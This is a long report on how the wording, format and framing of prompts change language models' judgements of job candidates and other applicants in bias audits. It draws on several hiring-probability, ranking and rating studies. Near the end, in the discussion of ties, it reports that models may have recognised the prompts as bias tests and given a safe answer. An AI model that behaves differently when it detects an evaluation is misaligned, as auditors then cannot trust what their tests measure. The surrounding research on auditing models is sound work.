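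The briefs offer a slightly better test of whether the remote-work penalty reflects the client's point of view or the freelancer's willingness to accept the job. Hoffmann and colleagues found that the penalty was larger for large companies than for small ones. A large company might well have stricter rules, but there is no obvious reason why a freelancer would mind an office more because the company is large. They also found that the penalty was smaller for full-time jobs. If it reflected the freelancer's willingness to accept, it should have been larger, since a freelancer who dislikes offices would presumably mind five days a week there more than three. Both results suggest that the penalty reflects the client's point of view, though only weakly, since we don't know which assumptions about freelancers or companies affect Gemini's scores.

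The acceptance explanation does not fit low rates well. Gemini took off about half a point for them, although a developer who asks for €300 should be pleased with an offer of €400 and the client should like the price. One of Gemini's justifications was that the rate "may indicate limited experience", even though the profile already stated the freelancer's experience. Gemini seems to have treated a low price as a sign of low quality, but Hoffmann and colleagues point out that a freelancer might instead be short of money or trying to win work.

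Developers with nine years of experience scored 0.07 points higher than those with five. If the scores reflected the chance that a candidate would decline the job, they might have been lower for overqualified developers. This isn't a very demanding test, because nine years is hardly excessive for a job that requires at least five. A strong reputation also raised scores considerably, although it should bring more offers from other clients and so make a developer more likely to decline.

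These results don't rule out that a candidate's chance of accepting affected the scores, because each regression weight combines all of an attribute's effects. Four more years of experience might add 0.3 points for ability and remove 0.23 for the risk of refusal, which would also come to +0.07. The model's justifications don't settle the matter either. For a freelancer who wanted part-time work, the model wrote in one justification that the schedule could change "during negotiations". That sounds like a judgment about whether the two parties would agree, but it could equally describe a flexible client.

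The profiles also gave the model little reason to doubt that the freelancers would accept the work. Marie's lists "Availability: Confirmed" and places her in the same region as the client. Availability wasn't one of the details that varied, so the other profiles presumably had the same line. That line makes a refusal less likely than it would be for a nurse who is happy in her current job, though Marie might still not want this particular project. Any effect of likely acceptance on the scores might be larger with ordinary résumés, which often don't say whether the person is looking for work.

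### A probability or a rating?

The scores averaged 6.5, with a standard deviation of 1.3 and a range from 3 to 9. Taken literally, a score of 6.5 means a 65% chance of being hired. If two freelancers with that score applied for the same job, their chances would add up to 130%, but the total cannot exceed 100% when the client hires one person.

Gemini saw one profile at a time and the prompt didn't mention any competitors, so it might have estimated how likely the client would be to hire Marie if nobody else applied. Those chances needn't add up to 100%, because each is for a different hypothetical situation. But they aren't the chances of being hired on a busy marketplace, so a client who used the scores to predict hires would be badly misled.

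Gemini seems more likely to have used the scale as a general rating, on which 6 or 7 means "fairly good". The printed prompt asks for a number from 0 to 10 but doesn't include the explanation that 2.5 means 25%, which appears only in the paper's text. Hoffmann and colleagues suggest that very low scores were rare because every profile was at least somewhat relevant to the job. Some relevance can justify a decent rating without making a hire likely.

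The way the attributes combined also fits a rating, though the evidence is weaker. If the scores were hiring probabilities, a preference for remote work that halved the chance of acceptance would lower a strong candidate's score from 8 to 4 and a weak candidate's from 4 to 2. A weighted sum would subtract the same number of points from both, and it fitted Gemini's scores well. But the measured penalty for preferring remote work was only half a point, or about 6% of the reference candidate's score. A 6% cut would lower a score of 5 by about 0.3 points, which is too close to half a point for the overall fit to show whether the penalty was proportional or fixed.

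If the scores are ratings, asking for a "quality score" might make less difference than the caveat suggests. A preference for working at home could lower the scores, so they evidently reflected more than ability. They look more like ratings of how well a freelancer suits a particular client, including price and working arrangements. Gemini might have counted price and working arrangements under a "quality score" prompt too, because they were in the profile.

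Hoffmann and colleagues describe their measure as both fit and hiring probability, writing that they had the model "evaluate candidate-project fit by assigning a hiring probability". They chose the probability to see how the model combined criteria beyond technical skills. They also say that a 10-point probability scale reflects current practice and cite four studies, but two of these, the audits by Armstrong and colleagues and by Gaebler and colleagues, used other scales.

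### What changed when the model ranked freelancers

In a smaller experiment, Hoffmann and colleagues had Gemini rank three randomly chosen profiles at a time by their probability of being hired for the same project. Skills became by far the most important attribute, while experience and reputation counted for less. Names, education and the prestige of past employers counted for more. The researchers suggest that these details make little difference when the model scores one person, but help it choose between people who are otherwise similar. If so, a fairness audit based on individual scores could miss a bias that appears when a recruiter asks for a ranking.

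The comparison is harder to interpret because it uses shares of the total weight. Suppose experience has a weight of 2.25, skills 0.7 and education 0.05, for a total of 3. If the weight of experience falls to 0.75 and the others stay the same, the total falls to 1.5. The share for skills then rises from 23% to 47%, and the share for education also doubles, though neither has any more effect than before. Names started so close to zero that doubling their share would hardly be noticeable, so the ranking task probably gave them some extra weight.

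The appendix also prints the same text for the ranking prompt as for the scoring prompt. It refers to one freelancer, asks for a score out of ten and never mentions a ranking. The error appears in both the workshop version and the later one. It may be only a copying mistake, but nobody can repeat the ranking experiment exactly or check how its wording differed. The experiment also doesn't test the caveat about acceptance, because the researchers say they asked about the probability of hiring in both tasks.

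### The missing comparison

No published test of the caveat had been found by early December 2026, though a few studies come close. A direct test would have one model score the same candidates under both wordings, and the candidates would have to differ in something that affects acceptance.

The closest comparison predates the Malt study. Armstrong and colleagues had GPT-3.5 score the same résumés with both their rating prompt and their hiring prompt. With the rating prompt, résumés with White names scored about 0.8 to 1.1 points out of 100 higher than those with names from the other groups, after a statistical adjustment for each group's share of workers in the occupation. The corresponding differences with the hiring prompt were all about 0.1 points or less.

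That suggests the wording mattered, but the adjustment makes the racial gap look larger than it was. The adjustment lowers a group's predicted score as its share rises, and white workers are the majority in all ten occupations. Recombining the two parts leaves an average gap of roughly 0.3 points or less for men under the rating prompt. The hiring prompt also told the model that it was helping with hiring decisions and labelled the scale differently. Most importantly, only the names varied within each occupation, so the study can't show whether the hiring question made the model give more weight to distance, pay or anything else that might lead a candidate to refuse.

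*Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (Gerszberg, Hamori and Lo, 2026) asked several models how qualified a candidate was and, separately, whether they would hire the candidate. Women did better than men with identical résumés on both questions, and the gap was much larger on the hiring question. However, the first question asked for a score from 1 to 10 and the second for a yes or no, so the change of format may partly explain why the gap was larger for hiring. Like the question Armstrong and colleagues used, the hiring question concerned only the employer's decision.

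Other recent work separates some of the relevant judgements without comparing these two. *Bias in the Tails* (2026) has a model rate competence, initiative and fit in a single reply, but it doesn't ask for a hiring probability. *De-conflating Preference and Qualification* (2026) describes a job-recommendation system that separates what a candidate wants from whether they meet the employer's requirements. The caveat rests on the same distinction, but the system is meant to find jobs for people.

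Malt's researchers have also used a question much closer to a quality score. In *An Efficient Long-Context Ranking Architecture With Calibrated LLM Distillation*, Jouanneau, Jouffroy and Palyart (2026), who all worked on the hiring-probability study, had a language model judge each freelancer's "suitability for the job" from 0 to 1 and used its answers to train a smaller, faster model. They wanted a measure of skills that didn't reproduce the biases in clients' past behaviour on the platform.

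The study's prompt defines a score of 0.4 as someone who "would probably not be able to do the job" and 0.8 as someone "ready to perform well". None of the score descriptions mentions price, remote work or willingness to accept. A model that followed them closely would give two equally skilled developers the same score even if one charged €100 more. A real model might not follow them that closely, since it still reads the whole profile.

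The results of the two Malt studies can't replace the missing comparison. The suitability prompt showed the model twelve freelancers at once, including at least one unsuitable and one perfect candidate, and defined each level of the scale in writing. The hiring-probability prompt showed one freelancer and didn't explain the scale. If the weights differed, any of these changes to the prompt could be the reason.

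## Do a model's answers change when the question asks for a different judgement?

In *Beyond Demographic Discrimination*, Bhargava, Bhattacharyya and colleagues at Amazon (2026) tested a larger change in the judgement requested than the switch from hiring probability to quality score. They showed six language models the same pairs of candidates twice, asking once which candidate was likely to succeed in the real world and once which should succeed. The first question asks for a forecast of what employers will do, which is a large part of a hiring probability. The second asks for a recommendation, which differs from a quality score but, like one, should depend on the candidates' merits and not on employers' prejudices.

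### The same candidates under two questions

The test has 697 scenarios in six fields, including housing, education and criminal justice, and 150 of them concern hiring. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the scenarios from templates. Each describes a decision about two people with identical qualifications, down to the exact numbers. In one, a pharmacy chain must choose between a White woman aged 18–30 and a Black woman aged 30–60 who have the same degree, licence and years of experience.

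In every hiring scenario, one candidate is White and the other belongs to a group that earlier research has found to be disadvantaged. Most pairs also differ in gender, age or both, so the results can't isolate the effect of race. Bhargava and colleagues state these traits directly rather than implying them through names. This removes doubt about each candidate's race, but it also makes it easier for the model to detect that the researchers are testing for bias.

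The forecasting prompt gives the scenario and the two profiles, then asks "which candidate will most likely be picked for the interview stage". The recommendation prompt gives the same facts but starts with "You are the final decision-maker" and replaces "most likely" with "should". For hiring, it also ends with "You must select one candidate".

For the recommendation, Bhargava and colleagues consider equal treatment the right answer because nothing relevant distinguishes the candidates, though they acknowledge that some people would favour the disadvantaged candidate in a tie. The forecast has no right answer in this test, so the researchers only record whether the model predicts the same outcome for both people and, if not, whom it favours. Declining to choose counts as predicting the same outcome. Another model, Claude Opus 4.8, sorted the replies. One of the researchers sorted a sample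 of 720 without seeing the model's labels and agreed with it on 98.8% of them.

The main measure is a subtraction:

separation = share with equal outcomes under "should" − share with equal outcomes under "likely"

A model that always predicts discrimination but always treats the candidates equally scores +1. A model that answers both questions alike scores 0. A negative score means that the model distinguishes between the candidates more often when it decides than when it predicts.

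### Why a forecast may include discrimination

Like a hiring probability, a forecast is accurate only if it reflects any discrimination by employers. A recommendation is different because whoever follows it takes part in the decision. A model can therefore predict that the pharmacy will interview the White woman and recommend treating both women equally without contradicting itself.

The size of the predicted disadvantage also matters, and this test can't measure it. In Bertrand and Mullainathan's experiment, employers called back about three applicants with White names for every two with Black names. If a single interview went to one of two equal candidates at those odds, the White candidate would get it 60% of the time. Someone guessing who got each interview would be right most often by naming the White candidate every time. A model that names the White candidate in nearly every scenario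 may therefore expect a modest disadvantage or a very large one. Asking the model for each candidate's probability of being hired could show which it expects.

### Results for hiring

The table shows how often each model gave both candidates the same outcome in the 150 hiring scenarios. The separations are in percentage points.

| Model | Same outcome, "likely" | Same outcome, "should" | Separation in hiring | Average separation, all six fields |
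|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3% | 15% | +12 | +52 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 26% | 41% | +15 | +55 |
| GPT-5.5 | 100% | 56% | −44 | −14 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 10% | 3% | −7 | +43 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 8% | 55% | +47 | +42 |
| Qwen3-32B | 89% | 65% | −24 | +6 |

Claude Opus 4.6's answers clearly changed with the question, although its separation in hiring is small. It predicted different outcomes for the two candidates in 97% of the scenarios, favouring the White candidate in about 96% of those. When asked to decide, it still usually chose one of the candidates, but it chose the White candidate slightly less than half the time. In 64 of the 150 scenarios, it predicted that one candidate would get the interview but chose the other.

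GPT-5.5 predicted the same outcome from an employer for two equal candidates in every hiring scenario, but it chose one of them itself in 66 scenarios. It probably did so because the question required it to select someone.

The models also disagreed about what employers would do, so two models can both treat a question as a forecast and still answer it differently. When they predicted a difference, Claude Sonnet 4.6 always predicted that employers would favour the White candidate, Mistral Large 3 did so about 95% of the time, and GPT-OSS 120B split its predictions almost evenly.

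### Which part of the wording mattered?

Between the hiring prompts, "likely" changes to "should", the model becomes the decision-maker, and it is told to select one person. Bhargava and colleagues removed the instruction to select one person from all 255 scenarios that had it, mostly about hiring and housing. Without it, the share of equal outcomes under "should" rose from 22% to 94% for Claude Opus 4.6 and from 4% to 76% for GPT-OSS 120B. For GPT-5.5 it rose from 53% to 100%, so that model gave practically the same answer to the "likely" and "should" questions. The instruction had therefore caused most of the choices between equal candidates.

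The order of the candidates also strongly affected those choices. Claude Sonnet 4.6 picked the White candidate for an interview 84% of the time when that candidate came first, but only about 5% of the time when that candidate came second. All six models favoured whoever came first. Averaged over both orders, each model's choices leaned towards the disadvantaged candidate. Order had less effect on most of the models' forecasts, though it did affect Qwen3-32B's hiring forecasts.

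In a smaller experiment, with 20 scenarios from each field, the researchers tried to distinguish the effect of the word "should" from that of the decision-maker's role. They used a simpler prompt without the instruction to select one person. With this prompt, the separation in hiring was 95 points for Claude Opus 4.6, 75 for Mistral Large 3 and 70 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. It was 25 or less for the other three, and zero for GPT-5.5.

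Bhargava and colleagues then replaced "should" with "does" but still told the model that it was the sole decision-maker. This changed the separation in hiring by no more than 10 points for any model. They conclude that the role, not the verb, makes the question a request for a recommendation. The experiment shows that the role is enough without "should", but they didn't test "should" without the role, so the word might also have an effect on its own.

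Removing "likely" from the forecasting prompt had a larger effect overall, even though the prompt still began "In the real world". Averaged across the six fields, GPT-OSS 120B's separation fell from 51 points to 6, and Claude Opus 4.6's fell from 83 to 55. In hiring, separation changed by at most 15 points, or three scenarios out of 20. Some models evidently give a forecast only when the prompt clearly asks for one.

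Many hiring prompts are unclear about which judgement they want. Armstrong and colleagues asked how likely "you" would be to hire someone, which words the question as a forecast but casts the model as the employer. The role may well affect the answer more than the forecast wording does. Hoffmann and colleagues asked for a "probability" but told the model to act as an expert in matching people with projects. An Arab man's name had almost no effect on the model's scores for developers, which suggests that the scores weren't forecasts of how clients would choose, unless the model predicted no discrimination.

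The benchmark results show that some models use the same facts about a person differently when they predict than when they decide. They don't show how a model would respond to a change from "hiring probability" to "quality score". The candidates have identical qualifications, so the answers can't show whether experience would count for more under one question. Getting an interview, unlike being hired, also doesn't depend on whether the candidate would accept the job.

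### People judge facts and rules differently

Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023) found in *Judging facts, judging norms* that people's answers also depend on the kind of judgement a question asks for. They invented a dress code, a school meal policy, a rule about dogs in flats and a policy for online comments. Each prohibited three features, such as high sugar content in a meal.

One group of people saw pictures or comments and said whether each of three features was present, without seeing the rule. The researchers counted an item as a violation if a person reported any of the three. Another group saw the rule and said whether the item broke it. For each rule, the researchers used both methods on 2,000 items and collected 20 judgements per item with each method. Since the rules depended only on the features, the two methods should have given the same results.

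People were less likely to find a violation when they judged directly whether a rule was broken. The average gap was under 8 percentage points for clothing and comments, and between 15 and 20 for meals and dogs. For more than a third of the meals, the difference between the groups was too large to be chance.

Balagopalan and colleagues checked several explanations for the difference. A third group judged the features with some context, such as the aim of finding out whether the clothes could be worn in an office or school, but the difference remained. Asking about compliance instead of violation had no clear effect, nor did changing the order of the rule and feature questions. The researchers suggest that people give others the benefit of the doubt when a judgement could harm someone. A hospital might see the same difference if it asked one recruiter whether a nurse's résumé shows "a long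 gap" and another whether the gap should disqualify the nurse.

Balagopalan and colleagues also trained image and text classifiers on each set of answers and tested how well the classifiers predicted people's direct judgements of whether the rules were broken. The classifiers trained on factual answers were less accurate and predicted too many violations. The loss of accuracy was about as large as the loss from discarding 50–95% of the training data.

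A chatbot may not show the same gap as these classifiers, because it learns from a vast mixture of text rather than from answers to one specific question. Malt's ranking model is a closer parallel, since Jouanneau and colleagues trained it on a larger model's suitability scores. A small model trained this way learns whichever judgement the question elicited from the larger model, and rewording the question after training won't change what it learned.

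Balagopalan's study shows that a difference between the answers to two questions needn't be a fault peculiar to language models. The parallel with hiring forecasts is inexact, because both of the study's groups judged something in front of them rather than predicting what another person would do.

### Does the model have one general impression?

A model could also form one overall opinion of a candidate and give roughly the same score whichever judgement the question asks for. Psychologists call this tendency in people the halo effect. For example, a recruiter who likes a nurse's manner may also overrate the nurse's organisation and technical skill.

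For *AVI-Personality* (2026), five professional recruiters watched video interviews for a management traineeship and rated applicants on four competencies, including integrity, and on overall performance. In a statistical analysis, all five ratings mostly reflected one common factor. The recruiters' general impression of an applicant may have influenced every rating (a halo effect), or applicants who were good in one respect may have tended to be good in the others.

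Studies of language models have the same ambiguity. They often report a correlation, which is 1 when two scores rise and fall exactly in step and 0 when they have no linear relationship. If the same nurses are strong in both skill and communication, the correlation between those scores will be high even when the model judges each quality perfectly.

Hu, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Are LLM-based Evaluators Confusing NLG Quality Criteria?*, had GPT-3.5 and human experts score summaries on four criteria, including fluency and relevance. Most of the correlations between criteria were significantly higher in the model's scores than in the experts'. To test whether the model was confusing the criteria, the researchers then altered summaries in ways that should affect only some of the scores. For example, changing "Josh will call Brian" to "Josh won't call Brian" makes a correct summary false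 but no less grammatical. Even GPT-4 confused criteria in these tests. The tests are better evidence of confusion than the correlations alone because the researchers changed one thing at a time.

A model can distinguish some criteria better than others. *Style Outweighs Substance* (2024) analysed 12,000 judgements that GPT-4o made of chatbot answers. GPT-4o's scores for correctness, completeness and style moved closely together, while its scores for safety and conciseness were largely separate. Those first three criteria all sound like parts of a good answer. By analogy, a model might confuse "quality" with "suitability" but still distinguish both from "likely to accept".

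Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025), in *When Judgment Becomes Noise*, found more merging with the same five criteria and four other models, including GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-R1-32B. On average across the models, most pairs of criteria had rank correlations above 0.93. When the researchers asked for one criterion at a time, the scores changed a lot, but the ranking of the chatbots stayed the same.

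However, another of their results doesn't fit a simple halo. If a single impression determined both the five criterion scores and the model's overall verdict, the scores should predict the verdict. They accounted for about 74% of the variation in GPT-4o-mini's verdicts, but only around 10% in those of DeepSeek-R1-32B when it answered without reasoning first. The five scores can therefore be closely correlated with one another and still leave much of the variation in the verdict unexplained.

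Later evidence suggests a weaker halo. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) had twelve models score 977 Brazilian exam essays on five writing skills. The average correlation between skills ranged from 0.48 to 0.79, depending on the model. After Sunkavalli used a statistical model to remove the effects of overall essay quality and rater strictness, the remaining correlations ranged from 0.15 to 0.49 and averaged 0.26.

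Sunkavalli also compared models with pairs of trained human raters on two sets of English essays, and the people did no better. On the first set, the median remaining correlation was 0.19 for the models, compared with 0.36 and 0.47 for the two people. On the second, it was 0.37, compared with 0.53 and 0.59. Sunkavalli regards the comparison as unresolved, partly because an earlier analysis gave the opposite result and the outcome depends heavily on how the halo is calculated.

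Asking about each skill in a separate request reduced the median remaining correlation from 0.31 to 0.16 among six cheaper models, and the correlation fell for five of the six. Part of what looks like a single opinion may therefore come from asking for several scores at once. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) used one request per criterion in its main tests for this reason.

Findings about essays and chatbot answers may not apply to job candidates, and there is less evidence about hiring. In *Bias in the Tails*, ratings of competence, initiative and fit showed similar patterns of instability when only the candidate's name changed. Without correlations between the ratings, we can't tell how well the models distinguished between the three qualities.

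### What this means for the two hiring questions

If a model's answers to the two questions differ as much as Claude Opus 4.6's answers to "likely" and "should" did, a hospital can't rely on an audit of one question to judge the scores from the other. The model's quality scores might show no racial gap, while its hiring probabilities show one because it predicts that employers will discriminate. It might also predict that nurses who live far away will refuse the job, although no one has shown that it would.

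A model that behaves like GPT-5.5 might give the same racial result under both wordings even if the rest of the score changes. A model that has learned to avoid the subject of race may leave it out of a forecast but still count a long commute or a high salary demand.

If the scores come largely from one general impression, the wording will have less effect on who gets an interview. But a hospital couldn't trust either label, because the "hiring probability" wouldn't be a real forecast and the "quality score" might include price or availability. The hospital would also learn little from asking for both scores in one reply, since they might agree mainly because the model produced them together.

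A high correlation wouldn't prove that the two scores use the same criteria, either. Suppose a model's quality scores for a large group of nurses have a standard deviation of 2 points out of ten. Its hiring probabilities, on the same scale, are identical except that it takes off 1.5 points for the half of the nurses who live far away. That penalty adds a standard deviation of 0.75. If distance is unrelated to quality, the correlation between the two scores is:

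2 / √(2² + 0.75²) ≈ 0.94

That correlation is about as high as those Feuer and colleagues found. Yet a distant nurse who scored 7.5 on quality would score 6 on hiring probability, below a local nurse who scored 6.5 on both.

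## How much do answer format and rewording matter when the judgement stays the same?

If a hospital switches from asking for a quality score to asking for a hiring probability, the numbers may change simply because a model's answers can change whenever the prompt does. The study by Gerszberg and colleagues has this problem because it changed the answer format along with the question. Before attributing a change to the new judgement, an auditor needs to know how much the answers change when the hospital keeps the same judgement and alters only the answer format or a few words of the question.

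### Scores and yes-or-no decisions

Roy and colleagues compared formats using 14 job descriptions from the Indian labour market, in fields such as software, law and medicine. For each job, they had GPT-5.6 write a résumé that met every requirement and nothing more. They made seven weaker versions by removing one, two or three required qualifications in every combination, and seven stronger versions by adding preferred qualifications in the same way. This gave 15 versions for each job, or 210 résumés in total. Experts who compared some pairs of résumés agreed with the intended order about 80% of the time, so most of the edits worked as planned.

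Each of four models judged every résumé 20 times. The table shows the number of jobs, out of 14, in which a model's average judgement fell after the résumé lost qualifications. The first number in each cell is for one lost qualification and the second is for three. For yes-or-no replies, a fall means the model shortlisted the résumé less often.

| Model | Yes or no | Rating, 1–5 | Score, 0–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
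| MiniMax-M3 | 1, 5 | 9, 10 | 12, 13 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 7, 12 | 13, 14 | 11, 14 |
| Nemotron-3-Ultra | 0, 2 | 6, 10 | 11, 14 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 10, 11 | 11, 13 | 14, 14 |

The comparison slightly favors the 0–100 score. An average of 20 scores nearly always changes a little, and random changes would lower it in about half the jobs, whereas yes-or-no answers show no change if the model says yes every time. But the average fell in 11 to 14 of the 14 jobs, well above half, so the scores did reflect real differences. The evidence is weaker for added qualifications, where Nemotron-3-Ultra's scores rose in only eight or nine jobs.

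For one of the jobs, a backend software engineer role, MiniMax-M3 gave the original résumé an average score of 72.0. The average was 59.5 when the résumé lost three required qualifications and 81.2 when it instead gained three preferred ones. The model still shortlisted every version on every attempt. These decisions are consistent with the scores, because the cut-off that best matched the two was 53, and all three averages are above that.

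For two of the models, a yes or no is fairly close to a score with a cut-off, so changing the format does little except lose detail. A single cut-off for all 14 jobs reproduced Nemotron-3-Ultra's decisions with a balanced accuracy of 98.7% and MiniMax-M3's with 91.8%. (Balanced accuracy is the average of the success rates on shortlisted and rejected résumés, so guessing gives 50%.) For DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GPT-OSS-120B, the figure was below 80%. These two may apply a different standard when they decide than when they score, or they may use a different cut-off for each job.

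The format also limits what an auditor can learn about a model's criteria. Roy and colleagues tested whether a job's three required qualifications had equal implicit weights. The weights clearly differed for 39 of the 56 combinations of job and model when the models gave scores, but for only 15 when they gave yes-or-no decisions. For the engineering job, GPT-OSS-120B deducted about 20 points for missing database skills but only about 4 for missing experience of automated testing. An auditor couldn't see such a difference if the model answered yes in both cases. A hospital that changed from scores to decisions might wrongly conclude that its model now treated every nursing certificate as equally important.

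Asking for more detail doesn't always help. On a checklist that asked models to mark each qualification as present, absent or unclear, MiniMax-M3 detected only 26% of missing required qualifications, compared with 87% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. But MiniMax-M3's overall scores fell in 13 of the 14 jobs when three qualifications were missing, so the scores reflected gaps that its checklists often failed to identify.

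### Choosing between equal candidates

Recruiters often want to know which of two candidates is better, but sometimes neither is. Whether an audit finds discrimination can depend on whether the model is allowed to answer "neither".

Chen and Xiao (2026), in *Beyond the Name*, tested this with 620 anonymised résumés for professional jobs in Sydney. They wrote 20 strong résumés and varied only a closing section on community work and interests, which suggested an Anglo, First Nations, Chinese, Indian or Vietnamese background with varying degrees of openness. Nine models, all small enough for the researchers to run themselves, compared each résumé with a copy without that section, in both orders.

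Seven of the nine models declared a tie in at least 94% of comparisons when the prompt allowed one. When the prompt forbade ties, the models overwhelmingly chose whichever résumé came first. They also favoured the résumé with more content, and having a closing section helped regardless of its content. Résumés with the section won 64.8% of their comparisons when it suggested no particular background and between 58.8% and 63.4% when it suggested one.

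Forced choices against an Anglo candidate gave an impact ratio of 0.39, or about 28 wins for every 72 losses, which would normally look like severe discrimination. The gap disappeared when the models could declare a tie, and Chen and Xiao call it spurious. The models' suitability scores support this conclusion, since any difference shared by the minority groups was less than 0.13 points out of 100.

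A forced choice exaggerates small differences, since a model that rates one nurse slightly higher than another may pick her every time. But calling the exaggerated difference "spurious" goes a bit far if the employer's own software also forbids ties. A hospital that had the model choose who gets its last interview slot would get the same lopsided results, however close the scores were.

Allowing ties also has a drawback, because a model may abstain even when one candidate is better. In *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*, Castleman, Shen and colleagues (2026) built pairs of résumés in which one candidate had one, two or three more relevant qualifications than the other, and further pairs in which the candidates were equal. Nine models could choose a candidate or abstain. For the median model, 93% of failures to choose the better candidate were abstentions. When only one qualification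 separated the candidates, GPT-4o-mini chose the better one just 50–59% of the time, depending on which model had written the résumés. In an audit, frequent ties might likewise hide a weak racial preference.

Castleman and colleagues also report that, for software engineering jobs, models favoured Black candidates when they had to choose and White candidates when they could abstain. But the paper's selection rates by race for those jobs are identical, model by model, to its rates by gender, which suggests a copying mistake.

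When a model sees several candidates at once, their order can also matter, though the favoured position differs between studies. Chen and Xiao, like Bhargava and colleagues, found that models making forced choices leaned towards the candidate who came first. But all four models that Roy and colleagues tested picked the stronger of two résumés more often when it came second. When it came first, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Nemotron-3-Ultra picked it less than half the time. Roy and colleagues conclude that these two models were then more likely to pick the weaker résumé, but some of the remaining replies may have been ties, which the format allowed. When the models ranked four résumés, shown in all 24 possible orders, the strongest was most likely to win if it came last.

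These studies used different models and prompts, and none explains why the favoured position changed. An auditor therefore can't correct for order by assuming first place is an advantage. Showing each pair in both orders is safer, though it doubles the number of requests.

### Does ranking reverse the bias found by rating?

If the format can create or remove a gap, it might also explain why audits disagree about which groups models favour. Lukk (2026) argues in *FairFund-Bench* that it can. Fourteen models judged 600 charity appeals for help with medical bills, rent or education, based on real campaigns from the fundraising site GoFundMe. Names suggested each person's race and gender. The models rated single appeals from 1 to 5 by priority, ranked several appeals by priority, and divided $10,000 among several people.

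Minority claimants received slightly higher ratings than White claimants when the models rated requests one at a time, but some minority groups were ranked slightly lower when the models compared requests side by side. Vohra and Ravikiran put the differences at 0.090 rating points in favor of Black claimants and 0.067 ranking positions against Asian claimants. They add that Lukk found no ranking penalty for Black claimants, so the "reversal" is partly a comparison of different groups.

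Lukk also compared obvious tests of bias with disguised ones. In an obvious test of racial bias, the requests in a prompt were identical except for the names, and the models mostly split the money equally. In a disguised test, the requests described different situations, and Lukk used many prompts to balance the names across those situations. The racial gap in money was $36 in the obvious tests and $121 in the disguised ones.

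The choice between rating and ranking can't explain all the disagreement among earlier audits. Lukk lists six studies in which the model judged people one at a time, and two found bias in favour of women and minorities while four found the opposite. In another study on the list, models favoured women's names when choosing among job candidates and men's names when setting salaries for individual candidates. The number of candidates in the prompt changed along with the task, so either could explain the difference.

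Vohra and Ravikiran tested whether Lukk's pattern also appears in hiring, lending and medical triage. They sent 40,726 requests to five recent models, including Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Terra. In each field, they paired each of 12 profiles with each of 40 names, so the groups had the same qualifications. The models rated the priority of single applications, made yes-or-no decisions about them, and ranked four at a time by priority, with ties allowed. Before collecting data, they chose their main test, which was whether the gap between Black and White job applicants reversed when the models ranked applications instead of rating them.

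The researchers found no reversal. The gap differed between the two formats by only 0.01 standard deviations, but the margin of error ran from −0.15 to +0.17, so this test alone couldn't rule out an effect as small as Lukk's. They had also planned 36 comparisons, one for each combination of three fields, four groups (Black, Hispanic, Asian and female applicants) and three formats. One or two of these would probably look significant by chance, so they applied a standard correction, after which none of the 36 was significant.

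The individual estimates for hiring were small. The models rated Black applicants 0.047 points higher than White ones, about half the advantage in Lukk's study. In the yes-or-no decisions, they shortlisted 56% of applications overall. The rate for Black applicants was 0.2 percentage points lower, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

A study may find no gap because it is too weak to detect one. To check for this, Vohra and Ravikiran added artificial gaps to the triage rankings and measured how much of each gap they recovered.

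| Planted gap | Recovered gap | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.33 to 0.62 |
| 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.14 to 0.25 |
| 0.10 | 0.08 | −0.07 to 0.22 |
| 0.05 | 0.03 | −0.12 to 0.17 |

The method reliably detected the two larger gaps. Its estimates of the smaller gaps were close to the true values, but nobody could have distinguished those estimates from zero without already knowing them. The effects in dispute are about the same size as these smaller gaps.

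For hiring, the researchers therefore added 3,000 ranking requests after seeing their first results. The gap between Black and White names in the combined data was 0.008 positions, and the data ruled out any gap larger than about 0.052, which is less than Lukk's 0.067. But Lukk's figure was for Asian claimants, so a ranking penalty of that size for Asian job applicants is still possible. Small penalties in lending and triage are also still possible, because the tests there were less sensitive.

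Vohra and Ravikiran also ran Lukk's charity requests through their procedure. Both effects were in the same direction as before, though neither was clearly different from zero. They suspect that something in the requests produces the pattern. Another possible explanation is that the new study allowed ties, which they describe as a departure from earlier side-by-side audits. They acknowledge that forcing a model to rank equal people might cause part of the reversal. The forced choices in Chen and Xiao's study make that plausible.

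The ties are hard to interpret. When four applications were identical except for the applicants' race, the models ranked all four equal every time. They also tied every time when the only difference was a hobby or a neighbourhood, so the ties weren't specific to race. Identical content may be enough to produce them. But the models may also have responded to the prompts as bias tests and given the safe answer, since in a follow-up question they described the hobby prompts as bias tests just as often as the racial ones, 89% of the time.

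In the disguised rankings, where the applications differed in quality, the one listed first gained an average of 0.11 positions, or about one place in every nine rankings. In standard deviations, this advantage was about twice the largest effect of race or gender (0.094 against 0.049), although the estimates are too imprecise to show which is larger. Vohra and Ravikiran rotated the names evenly through the positions, so the advantage couldn't produce a racial gap in their results. It could produce one if a hospital listed nurses alphabetically, because some surnames are more common in some ethnic groups.

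Switching the models from writing out a number to submitting their decisions through a software function, as they might in a recruitment system, had no detectable effect on the racial gaps, which stayed close to zero.

### Rewording the question

Vohra and Ravikiran also tried two paraphrases of their rating instruction for job applications. The average rating barely changed, from 3.18 out of 5 with the original to 3.21 and 3.26 with the paraphrases. But the first paraphrase appeared to turn a slight advantage for Black applicants into a disadvantage of 0.32 standard deviations.

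| Applications and wording | Black names | White names | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main experiment, original wording | 3.20 | 3.15 | +0.05 |
| Paraphrase test, new wording | 3.01 | 3.43 | −0.42 |
| Applications from the paraphrase test, original wording | 2.96 | 3.39 | −0.43 |

The paraphrase test used fewer combinations of names and applications, and the assignment schedule accidentally paired Black names with the weaker applications. The original wording therefore produced the same gap on those applications. When Vohra and Ravikiran compared the wordings on the same applications, the effect of the paraphrase shrank from −0.32 to −0.01. They then repeated the test with the applications shared out evenly and got +0.01. Without these checks, they might have reported that a trivial rewording reverses racial bias.

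Other reports of sensitivity to wording may have similar causes. *Flaw or Artifact?* (2025) tried twelve prompt templates and traced much of the apparent sensitivity to rigid scoring methods, which can mark a correct answer wrong because the model phrased it differently. The results varied much less when a language model graded the answers. This explanation matters less for hiring audits because the reply is usually a number or a yes or no.

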